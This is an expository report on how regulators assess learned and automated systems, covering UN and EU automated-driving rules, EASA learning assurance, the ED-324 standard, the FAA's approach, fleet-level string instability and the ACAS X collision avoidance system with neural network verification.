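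The safety case could fill part of this gap without any new rule. The operational design domain must describe the traffic in which the ADS will work, and the manufacturer must consider situations that it can reasonably foresee. A company that plans to put a thousand robotaxis in one city can foresee that they will meet one another. An authority could ask for simulations in which a large share of the traffic runs the same policy, and could reject the case if the company had none. Authorities may not ask, however, because neither the driver benchmark nor the UK's examples of disruption would prompt them to.

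### The second phase and end-to-end systems

The working group has already begun to revise the two regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the group's mandate includes at least two planned rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The topics include in-service monitoring, safety case requirements, system updates and rules on recognising other countries' approvals.

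Connectivity comes up mainly through remote support. A British paper from October 2026 distinguishes four kinds: disabling an ADS from a distance, observing a fleet, giving information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and driving the vehicle remotely. The paper suggests clarifying these terms first and then perhaps adding requirements for what an ADS does when expected support does not arrive. For a fleet, such requirements may be the most useful item on the list, because one network failure can cut off every vehicle at once, and staff who normally help one car at a time may face hundreds of requests when the connection returns.

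Another British paper, written with the country's vehicle approval agency, considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle that carries it. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment for each one. The paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Separate approval would also make it easier for one policy and its flaws to spread across several brands.

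Japan's October paper deals with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. According to the paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. The paper also raises concerns that people have limited insight into how the model reaches its decisions, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

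The last of these affects the safety case most directly. In a car with separate modules, an investigator can check whether the perception software missed a cyclist or the planning software responded badly to one that had been detected. The company can then correct the relevant claim in its safety case. An end-to-end model may not explicitly identify the cyclist at any stage, in which case the investigator cannot tell which claim was wrong. In-service monitoring uses findings from failures to update the safety case, so it is less useful when the cause of a failure is unknown.

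Japan recommends that the group identify the issues and discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements before drafting amendments. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through companies' procedures for data, development and monitoring instead of technical tests, partly to avoid requiring a new approval whenever a model changes.

### Europe, the United States and Great Britain

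| Regime | Decision before deployment | Who judges the safety argument | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Type approval | The approval authority | Members can object until late January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type approval, with national rules for services | A national authority | In force, with amendments from 2026 |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states issue permits | No federal body before sale | NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance |
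| Great Britain | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act | The Secretary of State | Law passed in 2024, not yet fully in operation |

The EU's 2022 regulation combines performance requirements and tests with documents that set out the manufacturer's argument for safety. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the documents are necessary because the systems are so complex. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, EU law has admitted driverless vehicles through a small-series scheme, which exempts a vehicle type from certain approval rules if registrations stay within 1,500 a year across the Union. That limit slows the growth of a fleet but is not a fleet safety rule, since a company could put all 1,500 vehicles in one city.

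The UN approach fits poorly with US law. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, whereas a safety case is a documented argument. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate regulation on documentation and then audit them, without approving them before the vehicles are sold.

For now NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for public comments, due to close a year later. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, driverless deployment and fleet operations. NHTSA plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and then combine them. The agency has also sought comments on its interim guidance for exemptions that would let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially. A chapter on fleet operations could cover vehicles that share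 a policy, but companies would not have to follow it.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses almost the same benchmark as the UN texts, "careful and competent human drivers". The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims at this level or better. It then authorises vehicles, each of which needs a company responsible for how it drives. Journeys without a responsible person on board also need a licensed operator. The government has planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

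The principles' second aim under the Act is that road safety in Great Britain should be better with authorised vehicles than without them. This aim concerns the combined effect of all the vehicles on the road. A fleet of individually careful cars could meet the driver benchmark but still count against this aim if the cars regularly blocked ambulances. How much the aim matters in practice will depend on what companies must show under the principles.

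### Who checks the argument

The strongest reason to prefer safety cases is that the technology keeps changing. A safety case can claim that the car does not hit pedestrians, whatever its design, and the company that built the car knows best what evidence could support that claim. A rule that an object detector must recognise 99 per cent of pedestrians would not apply to an end-to-end model without a separate detector. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft for roughly this reason, preferring rules about what an ADS must achieve to rules about sensors or algorithms.

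But the company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the car. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This has happened in other industries. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

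Under type approval, the manufacturer writes the safety case, but an authority reviews it, audits the company and can demand more tests. This answers the charge of self-attestation only if the authority has the expertise to find a weak argument. According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth that the draft envisages. The Alliance opposes approval before sale and so has an interest in saying this, but there is other evidence for its claim. A new UN workshop for comparing interpretations of the two regulations first met in October 2026. A British review for the working group also found that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

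Mutual recognition could spread the problem. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the UK answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. Manufacturers can generally choose where to apply, so vehicles approved after a weak review in one country could be driven in many others.

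An independent reviewer would help, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, because outsiders are scarce and would see trade secrets. AAMVA wants third-party review and public summaries of each safety case. Internal reviewers may well understand the system better and catch more technical errors, but outsiders are more likely to question the scope of the case. A public summary would let a city's traffic engineers see whether the company had made any claim about what happens when its vehicles meet one another.

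## Assurance of trained models in aviation

A carmaker writing a safety case can largely choose how to show that a trained system is safe. Aviation authorities also expect to see how the developer built the software, but a trained network cannot be traced from requirements to code in the usual way. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a set of planned activities through which a developer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data outside its training set. EASA described the process in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance.

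### Learning assurance step by step

One of EASA's examples is a model that predicts how fast an airliner will climb or descend. It suits the process well because years of flight records show how fast airliners actually climbed.

The developer first describes who will use the model's predictions and for what task. The assurance level is then set by a safety assessment of what could happen if a prediction is wrong. For airborne equipment, the levels run from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to D, where the effects are minor. Higher levels require more evidence. The developer also writes requirements for the model, such as the largest error that users can tolerate.

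The next step is to define the operational design domain. The developer lists the conditions that affect the climb rate, such as altitude, weight and temperature, and sets a range for each. The ranges can depend on one another, since a heavy aircraft cannot climb as high as a light one. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, the agency regards the domain as a proxy for traceability. An engineer can check whether the model made a prediction under conditions the developer declared, even though nobody can trace the prediction back to a rule.

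Data management comes next. The developer collects flight records that cover the domain, corrects mistakes, labels each record with the true climb rate and divides the records into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose between versions, and leaves the test set unused until the end. In safety-related uses, no record in the test set may also appear in the other two. The developer can look for gaps by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the records in each. If the domain has five parameters with ten ranges each, there are 100,000 boxes, and an empty one might mean that the records include no heavy aircraft leaving a high airport on a hot day. The records should also be independent samples, in roughly the proportions that the model will encounter in service.

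The developer then trains the model, documents how its error falls and shows that the training is reproducible. Verification uses the test set. A developer who changes the model in response to poor results may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. Other tests add sensor noise, severe weather and inputs from outside the domain, or search for inputs that cause large errors.

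EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. One formula in its guidance comes from statistical learning theory:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here G is the difference between the error on the training data and the error in service, N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the patterns this kind of model can fit, and δ is the probability that the limit on G does not hold. With a million examples, a d of 5,000 and a δ of 1 per cent, G could be as much as 0.17, so a model that was wrong on 1 per cent of its training examples might be wrong 18 per cent of the time in service. A hundred million examples would reduce the limit to about 0.02. EASA acknowledges that for neural networks such limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. A large, separate test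 set can give a tighter limit.

Once the model passes its test, the developer freezes its parameters and converts it to run on the target computer. Conversion can change how the computer stores numbers, which may alter the results slightly, so the developer repeats the test on that computer and explains any differences. Existing software standards cover the program that runs the model, but the hardware guidance does not yet cover the peculiarities of graphics processors.

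The developer connects the model to its sensors and the rest of the system, then tests the integrated system against the requirements and uses the measured errors to update the safety assessment. A monitor should detect inputs from outside the domain, and the system needs a safe response to them.

EASA does not yet consider this evidence sufficient for the most critical functions. It will initially reject trained components at levels A and B, and will accept models that learn from unlabelled data at level D only. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, so two developers could follow the same guidance and produce evidence that is hard to compare.

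### EASA's AI levels

EASA separately classifies each system by how much authority people keep over it. Suppose ten aircraft approach a runway in a line, each with a learned controller that adjusts the aircraft's speed to stay 90 seconds behind the one ahead. The controller's classification depends on what it does and who supervises it.

| Level | Authority of the person | What the spacing controller would do | Covered by EASA's 2025 proposal? |
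|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Full | Show the pilot the predicted gap | Yes |
| 1B | Full | Suggest a speed for the pilot to set | Yes |
| 2A | Full | Change the speed itself, while the pilot can check and reverse every change | Yes |
| 2B | Partial | Choose some speeds on its own and share out tasks with the pilot during the approach | Yes |
| 3A | Limited, after an alert | Space ten drones while one remote operator responds to alerts | No |
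| 3B | None | Space ten drones with nobody supervising | No |

A fleet that coordinates without a human decision therefore belongs at Level 3. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

Ten airliners with pilots would be classified differently, because the levels describe the relationship between a system and the person using it. If every pilot can override the controller in their own aircraft, each controller is at Level 2, even though nobody decides how the ten aircraft arrange themselves as a group. The override gives limited protection against a problem in the group. The seventh pilot can see that the aircraft ahead has slowed, but may not know that the slowdown has been growing since the second aircraft. When that pilot overrides the controller, the controllers in the three aircraft behind must respond to behaviour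 they may not have been trained on. EASA wants developers to choose the higher level when in doubt, which would give an authority some grounds for treating the ten controllers as a single Level 3 system.

Assuring trained models is a practical question because EASA expects AI to be used in coordinating air traffic. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution for air traffic control among the uses, along with conflict management for drone traffic.

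### Proposed rules in Europe

EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and, like Issue 02, leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

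The proposal is generic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. Until they are added, the specifications have no effect on, for example, an air traffic control provider. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a list of its recent work on AI that did not include the second proposal.

Pilots criticized the first proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. Learning assurance does not fully answer this objection. EASA asks for explanations suited to each user, but most of the assurance comes from statistics about a model's performance, and a model can perform well without anyone knowing how it reaches its answers.

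Developers who cannot wait for the rules can ask an authority for conditions specific to their project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is one such special condition, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). It draws on EASA's framework because the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

Meanwhile, the guidance is moving ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning and Level 3. For Level 3, it describes oversight by either a remote person who steps in after an alert or an independent system that takes that person's place. The second option could suit a large drone fleet, since no operator can follow a hundred aircraft at once. But that system would need its own evidence, and if its developer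 tested it in the same simulator as the fleet, both could have the same blind spots.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

European and US authorities approve ordinary airborne software using a jointly written standard, DO-178C. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, want to provide an equivalent for machine learning. Their joint committee, created in 2019, is writing a document that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The document follows much the same steps as EASA's guidance and would let a developer prepare one set of evidence for several authorities.

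The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only up to level C for airborne systems, and to air traffic control equipment. For ground software, the draft admits the second most demanding of the four European software levels, which EASA will not initially accept under Issue 02. An air traffic control tool could therefore comply with the standard and still be too critical for EASA.

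The standard, ED-324, has not been published. The committee's first SAE ballot, in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and publication was due at that time in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The delay affects EASA, which had wanted the standard in time to support its new rules.

Reinforcement learning is on a separate, slower schedule. The committee plans a report on where ED-324 falls short for policies trained this way, and EUROCAE's target date for it is 30 June 2027. The requirements to fill those gaps are due in a second issue of the standard, for which the 2025 presentation gave no date. A company with such a policy therefore cannot expect a common standard before the second half of 2027, and probably not until well after that. Until then, it has to agree with each authority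 on what evidence to provide. In Europe, EASA's draft Issue 03 is a starting point.

A developer might try to get around the exclusion by running the finished policy in simulation, recording millions of situations and responses, and training a second network to imitate them. The second network would have learned from labelled examples, as the standard requires, but a low error on the test set would show only that it behaves like the original. An authority should then ask why the original's responses are correct, because EASA's guidance requires developers to verify the labels as well as the model.

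### The FAA's approach

The FAA started from individual applications, while EASA began with general guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares EASA's approach with the seven principles in the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance. The FAA wants to work within the existing aviation system, both assure the safety of AI and use AI to improve safety, avoid describing AI as if it were a person, separate "learned" from "learning" systems, proceed incrementally, gain experience first where the risk is lower, and rely on industry standards. Avoiding personification is meant to keep designers and developers accountable for what their systems do.

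The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, documents in which it and an applicant agree on the evidence for a particular project. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose this function as a low-risk trial at level D. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. They agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing requirements, and the FAA approved the issue paper. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

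The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but this network had an unusual advantage. It replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power but can supply a reference answer for any flight. A spacing policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference, so its developer can measure whether the aircraft kept their distance but not whether each speed change was right.

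Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has reservations about ED-324, because it thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA would rather see requirements and evidence for the deployed system's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and data coverage of valid inputs. This approach seems to suit reinforcement learning better, since most of these properties can be measured no matter how the developer trained the model. Precision is an exception because the FAA defines it as agreement with the expected output in the modelling data, and a policy trained by reward has no expected output.

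*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a research report for the FAA, casts more doubt on existing procedures. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and assessed methods for verifying trained models and limiting the damage from their errors. These methods included contingency management and run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller near an unsafe state. The report finds that it is uncertain how to certify AI with confidence in functions such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, better ways of handling uncertainty in the models, and more research on real-time monitoring. These findings are compatible with the Collins case, where a pilot could ignore a bad recommendation,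 but they suggest that the FAA will find it harder to extend the same method to functions that control the aircraft.

### A spacing controller for ten aircraft

In this version of the earlier example, the ten aircraft in a line are airliners with pilots. The developer trained one policy by multi-agent reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding gaps close to 90 seconds and penalising large speed changes, then froze the policy and copied it into all ten aircraft. Even if an authority agreed to ignore the exclusion of reinforcement learning and apply the rest of the process as written, several steps would still assume that the developer has a fixed data set, or that the model's actions do not affect its surroundings.

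| Step | What the developer does | Assumes a fixed data set? | Assumes surroundings independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Sets the gap and the permitted error | No | Yes, if they describe one aircraft at a time |
| Operational design domain | Sets ranges for winds, gaps and speeds | No | Not for winds; yes for gaps and speeds |
| Data management | Collects, labels and divides examples | Yes | Yes |
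| Training | Adjusts the policy's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Verification | Measures errors and limits on them | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation | Compares the aircraft's computer with the original network | Yes, when it reuses the test set | No, because both receive identical inputs |
| Integration | Tests the controller with real sensors and engines | No | Yes, if only one aircraft takes part |

The reason is clearest in the mathematics. For the climb model, the expected error in service is

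$$E_{\text{out}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[m(f,x)\right],$$

where f is the model, x is a set of flight conditions, m is the size of the error and D describes how often each set of conditions occurs. Installing a new version of the model leaves D more or less unchanged. For the spacing controller, x includes the gap to the aircraft ahead and that aircraft's speed, both of which result from earlier decisions by the same policy π:

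$$E_{\text{out}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\pi}}\left[m(\pi,x)\right].$$

If the developer retrains π to correct a fault, D_π changes too, and the old test set describes traffic that no longer occurs. The formula for the limit on G has the same weakness because it assumes that training examples and service conditions come from one fixed distribution.

The developer can partly solve this problem by setting aside scenarios instead of records. A scenario might specify the wind, the starting positions and an unexpected slowdown by the first aircraft. After each change to the policy, the developer reruns all the reserved scenarios with ten aircraft, which generates new test data from the current policy. EASA's guidance already refers to "data or scenarios" in places, so this would be a modest extension. The results would still depend on the simulator's accuracy.

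Testing one aircraft at a time could miss a serious fault. Suppose recordings of today's traffic show the aircraft ahead slowing by up to 20 knots, and the developer uses that figure as the limit of the operational design domain. The learned controller overreacts, slowing its own aircraft by 10 per cent more than the aircraft ahead. At the 20-knot limit, it slows by 22 knots, an error of 2 knots. If the requirement allows an error of 3 knots, the controller passes every test up to that limit.

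Now put ten of these aircraft in a line and let the first slow by 10 knots. The k-th aircraft slows by

$$10 \times 1.1^{\,k-1} \text{ knots}.$$

The second slows by 11 knots, the eighth by 19.5 and the ninth by 21.4. The tenth controller is outside its operational design domain, although no controller exceeded the permitted error. A monitor that works as EASA intends would detect this and could hand control to the pilot, but only after the disturbance had more than doubled.

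Once an engineer has recognised this fault, it is easy to prevent. Control engineers call it string instability. The developer could require that no aircraft slow by more than the one ahead, and could check this by testing a single controller. Behaviours that the policies developed together in training are harder to prevent, because perhaps nobody knows what to prohibit. The developer could at least include the neighbouring controllers in the operational design domain, by stating which software versions may fly in the same line and how many conventional aircraft may join it. Air traffic controllers would then need to know what software each arriving aircraft carries.

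### The case for system-level assessment

SAE International and EUROCAE answer the criticism that model-level assurance is too weak by pointing out that ED-324 fits inside an existing process that assesses the safety of the whole system. A developer must still analyse the hazards of the function, and cannot use the standard if the analysis assigns the model a level above C. The system's requirements then determine how well the model must perform and how good its data must be. Once deployed, the model is software, and whether it qualifies depends only on whether it meets its requirements.

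This reply is convincing for many hazards. The developer of the spacing controller could add a conventional monitor that disconnects the controller whenever the gap falls below 60 seconds. The monitor would work whether the network's error came from a wrong wind estimate, unfamiliar traffic or bad behaviour learned from its neighbours. Engineers could verify the monitor by traditional methods, and they would not need to explain the network's error to limit its consequences.

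However, the reply depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system. In aircraft certification, the system is usually the equipment on one aircraft. An assessor who studies one spacing controller could approve the monitor without considering what happens when five aircraft in the same line disconnect within a minute and their pilots all adjust speed at once. The assessment of the air traffic service could examine that case, since it covers how a change interacts with its operating environment. The people doing that assessment would need someone to give them a model of the learned controller accurate enough to simulate the whole line.

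Under an EASA rule for equipment within a single system, designers who duplicate a function for reliability should check that the supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. Safety assessors could apply the same check to a line of aircraft without a new theory of machine learning. Ten copies of one policy would fail it if anyone counted on them as independent safeguards, for example by assuming that the aircraft behind will correct the mistakes of the one ahead.

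The committee's reply also depends on the standard's restriction to supervised, offline learning, which excludes this controller. The committee's presentation lists that restriction among the standard's safeguards because it keeps out some of the risk. The committee therefore did not claim that system-level assessment can handle policies trained together by reinforcement learning. When the second issue of the standard admits reinforcement learning, it will remove that safeguard, and the system-level assessment will have to cover risks that the first issue avoids.

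## Approving coordinated collision avoidance between aircraft

Aviation authorities have already accepted ACAS X, a collision avoidance system whose advice to climb or descend comes from a table of numbers calculated by a computer. The systems on two approaching aircraft must select compatible manoeuvres within seconds. Because ACAS X coordinates aircraft using a computed policy, it is the closest precedent for approving a learned traffic controller.

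ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that regulators require on large airliners. Both warn pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision looks likely, issue a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend". Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one rule could affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict, so even small changes needed extensive analysis.

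The family includes ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, and ACAS Xo, a mode for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists the others: ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, ACAS sXu for smaller drones, and ACAS Xr, then under development, for helicopters and new kinds of air taxi.

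### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The developers described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with four parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything relevant from the past.

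For vertical advisories, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and pilots take varying amounts of time to respond. A near collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert carries a small one.

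A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of possible collision. The expected cost of taking action a in state s is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where c is the immediate cost and P is the probability of reaching state s′ next. Suppose a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. If waiting another second has an expected cost of 0.005, while an immediate climb costs 0.01 for the alert plus 0.001 for the remaining risk, the system stays silent. If the other aircraft then descends and the cost of waiting rises to 0.05, the system tells the pilot to climb.

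The computer stores these costs in a table, with an entry for every combination of state and action. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes an early version that had up to 10 million states, took about 10 minutes to compute on a desktop machine and filled 300 megabytes. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state once a second, looks up the costs and chooses the action with the lowest cost. Because the sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in.

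The early version issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in simulated approaches to parallel runways. The developers had not modelled those approaches, so the optimisation treated aircraft flying normally side by side as a threat.

### Agreeing on opposite manoeuvres

Two aircraft can measure the same encounter differently because each has its own sensor errors. If the system directed both to climb, it could cause the collision it is meant to prevent. ACAS X avoids this by using the same coordination protocol as TCAS, which also allows the two systems to work together.

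Every aircraft's transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address leads. If the leader's table favours a climb, the leader sends the message "do not climb". The other aircraft's equipment then adds a very large penalty to every climbing advisory and so chooses among the descending ones. If both aircraft select incompatible advisories at the same moment, the one with the higher address has to reverse. This tie-break works without negotiation because the addresses never change during an encounter.

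Turns are more complicated because two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for instance both to their right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. ACAS Xu therefore has a second table for choosing the message. The developers computed it with another Markov decision process, in which the actions are messages such as "do not turn left". People defined the messages, and the computation determined when to send each one.

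The ACAS X advisory table was optimised against an intruder that moves at random, rather than trained jointly with another copy of the system, so it does not depend on how another copy behaves. Two aircraft coordinate through a written convention that any manufacturer can implement and any examiner can read.

The protocol does not help if a pilot ignores the advice. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided.

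With three or more aircraft, ACAS X considers each intruder separately and combines the results. If climbing has an expected penalty of 0.02 against one intruder and 0.30 against another, while descending has penalties of 0.10 and 0.12, the system descends, because the worst penalty for descending (0.12) is lower than the worst for climbing (0.30). This calculation is fast, but it leaves out how the intruders will react to each other.

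### The risk ratio

Real collisions are too rare to serve as a measure, so developers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

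Suppose a set of simulated encounters would produce 1,000 near collisions without a collision avoidance system. With the system, 30 of them still occur, and 10 new ones occur in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. Analysts report the 30 "unresolved" and 10 "induced" cases separately because a system that often causes near collisions would be hard to accept even if its total were low.

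EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, published the largest set of figures in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), written for EASA. Its simulated traffic contained 3,835 near collisions without any avoidance system. TCAS had a risk ratio of about 4.9 per cent, equivalent to about 188 near collisions. ACAS Xa had a ratio of 3.7 to 4.2 per cent, or about 142 to 161 near collisions, and the ratio was lower when the other aircraft broadcast their own positions.

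These percentages are more useful for comparing systems than as absolute measures of safety. An older analysis cited by Katz and colleagues found that TCAS reduced risk by a factor of about 62, a ratio of 1.6 per cent, when both aircraft carried it and both crews followed it. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, the ratio for equipped pairs was below 0.2 per cent. TCAS had the same purpose in both analyses, but the simulated encounters and assumptions differed.

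### The evidence that authorities accepted

To produce such figures, analysts first need realistic encounters. They find close approaches in radar recordings, extract features such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fit a statistical model that preserves the relationships between those features. They then draw new encounters from the model. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report that some models were based on fewer than 2,000 recorded encounters and one on 427,367.

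EUROCONTROL started with 12 million flight hours of radar data from six air navigation providers. It removed the effects of recorded TCAS advisories so that its safety model would describe how aircraft behave before any collision avoidance system intervenes. It based the model on 22,876 recorded encounters and used it to generate 9 million encounters. It then simulated these with ACAS Xa and TCAS under different assumptions about pilots and sensors, which took about three months of cloud computing.

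Nearly three-quarters of those encounters were between two equipped aircraft at altitudes from about 5,000 to 13,500 feet, because EUROCONTROL had found a weakness in such encounters and needed enough cases to measure it. In some encounters where one aircraft followed another vertically, ACAS Xa issued a level-off instruction that took the aircraft through the other's altitude and reduced the separation. Between equipped aircraft, this happened only when ACAS Xa had the leader's role, so a test that always gave it the follower's role would have missed the problem.

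EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa. The added risk in that altitude band was small compared with the overall benefit, and ACAS Xa reduced risk by up to 47 per cent relative to TCAS when one of the two pilots did not respond. It also cut the number of resolution advisories in recorded encounters from 1,624 to 638. This matters for safety because pilots who receive many unnecessary alerts may start to ignore them.

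ACAS Xa failed one of the European criteria. The criterion required a corrective advisory in at least 95 per cent of very close encounters, but ACAS Xa issued none in 13 of the 86 in the radar data, compared with 2 for TCAS. The standards groups judged this acceptable in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk overall. EUROCONTROL found that the aircraft in the encounters without advisories were converging very slowly, and that the missing advisories had no substantial effect on collision risk.

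The evidence included flight tests as well as simulation. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which developers repeatedly measured performance and adjusted the logic. In two major flight tests, aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters, which let the team check its simulations against real flights. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary US operations then showed that the traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes. Researchers also used reinforcement learning to search prototypes for likely failures, a method that *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes.

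ACAS X became a common technical standard. RTCA, the US body that develops aviation equipment standards, accepted it in September 2018. RTCA and EUROCAE normally publish such standards jointly, and the standard for ACAS Xa includes the decision logic as computer code. The FAA issued its corresponding order for manufacturers, TSO-C219, in February 2020. Each manufacturer must still show that its equipment complies, and each aircraft type needs approval for the installation.

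EUROCONTROL estimates that its simulations can measure the risk ratio to within about 0.1 percentage points, but warns that one unforeseen kind of encounter could change the result. The model's results have already differed from radar data on large departures from the planned altitude. ACAS Xa caused 39 per cent more of these than TCAS in recorded encounters, but 24 per cent fewer in the model. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings and recommended monitoring the system in service.

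### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu needs a large table because its horizontal advisories depend on seven variables. In the 2010s, researchers compressed an early version of the table into 45 small neural networks that approximate its values. Each network covered one combination of two variables, the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. It took the other five variables as inputs and had five outputs, one for each advisory from "clear of conflict" to "strong right".

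Testing individual points cannot rule out a dangerous answer between them. In 2017, researchers at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can check every input in a continuous range. Each unit in these networks either passes on a positive number (active) or outputs zero (inactive). A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to.

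The researchers used this method to prove several properties of the networks. One was that, if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching within a specified range of distances and speeds, the network will not output "clear of conflict". The program also found an input that violated another property. These networks became a standard test for verification software, and *UR4NNV* (2024) still uses them with ten such properties.

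These proofs cover one advisory at a time, but a collision results from a sequence of advisories and the resulting movements. For example, a network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right", satisfying the properties each time while the aircraft continues almost straight ahead. Researchers therefore turned to closed-loop verification, which includes the aircraft's motion. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) frames the task as proving that the aircraft cannot reach an unsafe state within a given time.

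In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) divided the possible states into small cells. They started from cells in which the aircraft had collided and worked backwards to find earlier states that could lead there. When the method could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller until they found collisions that the actual networks allowed. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder flying in a straight line, so harsh test conditions do not explain the failures.

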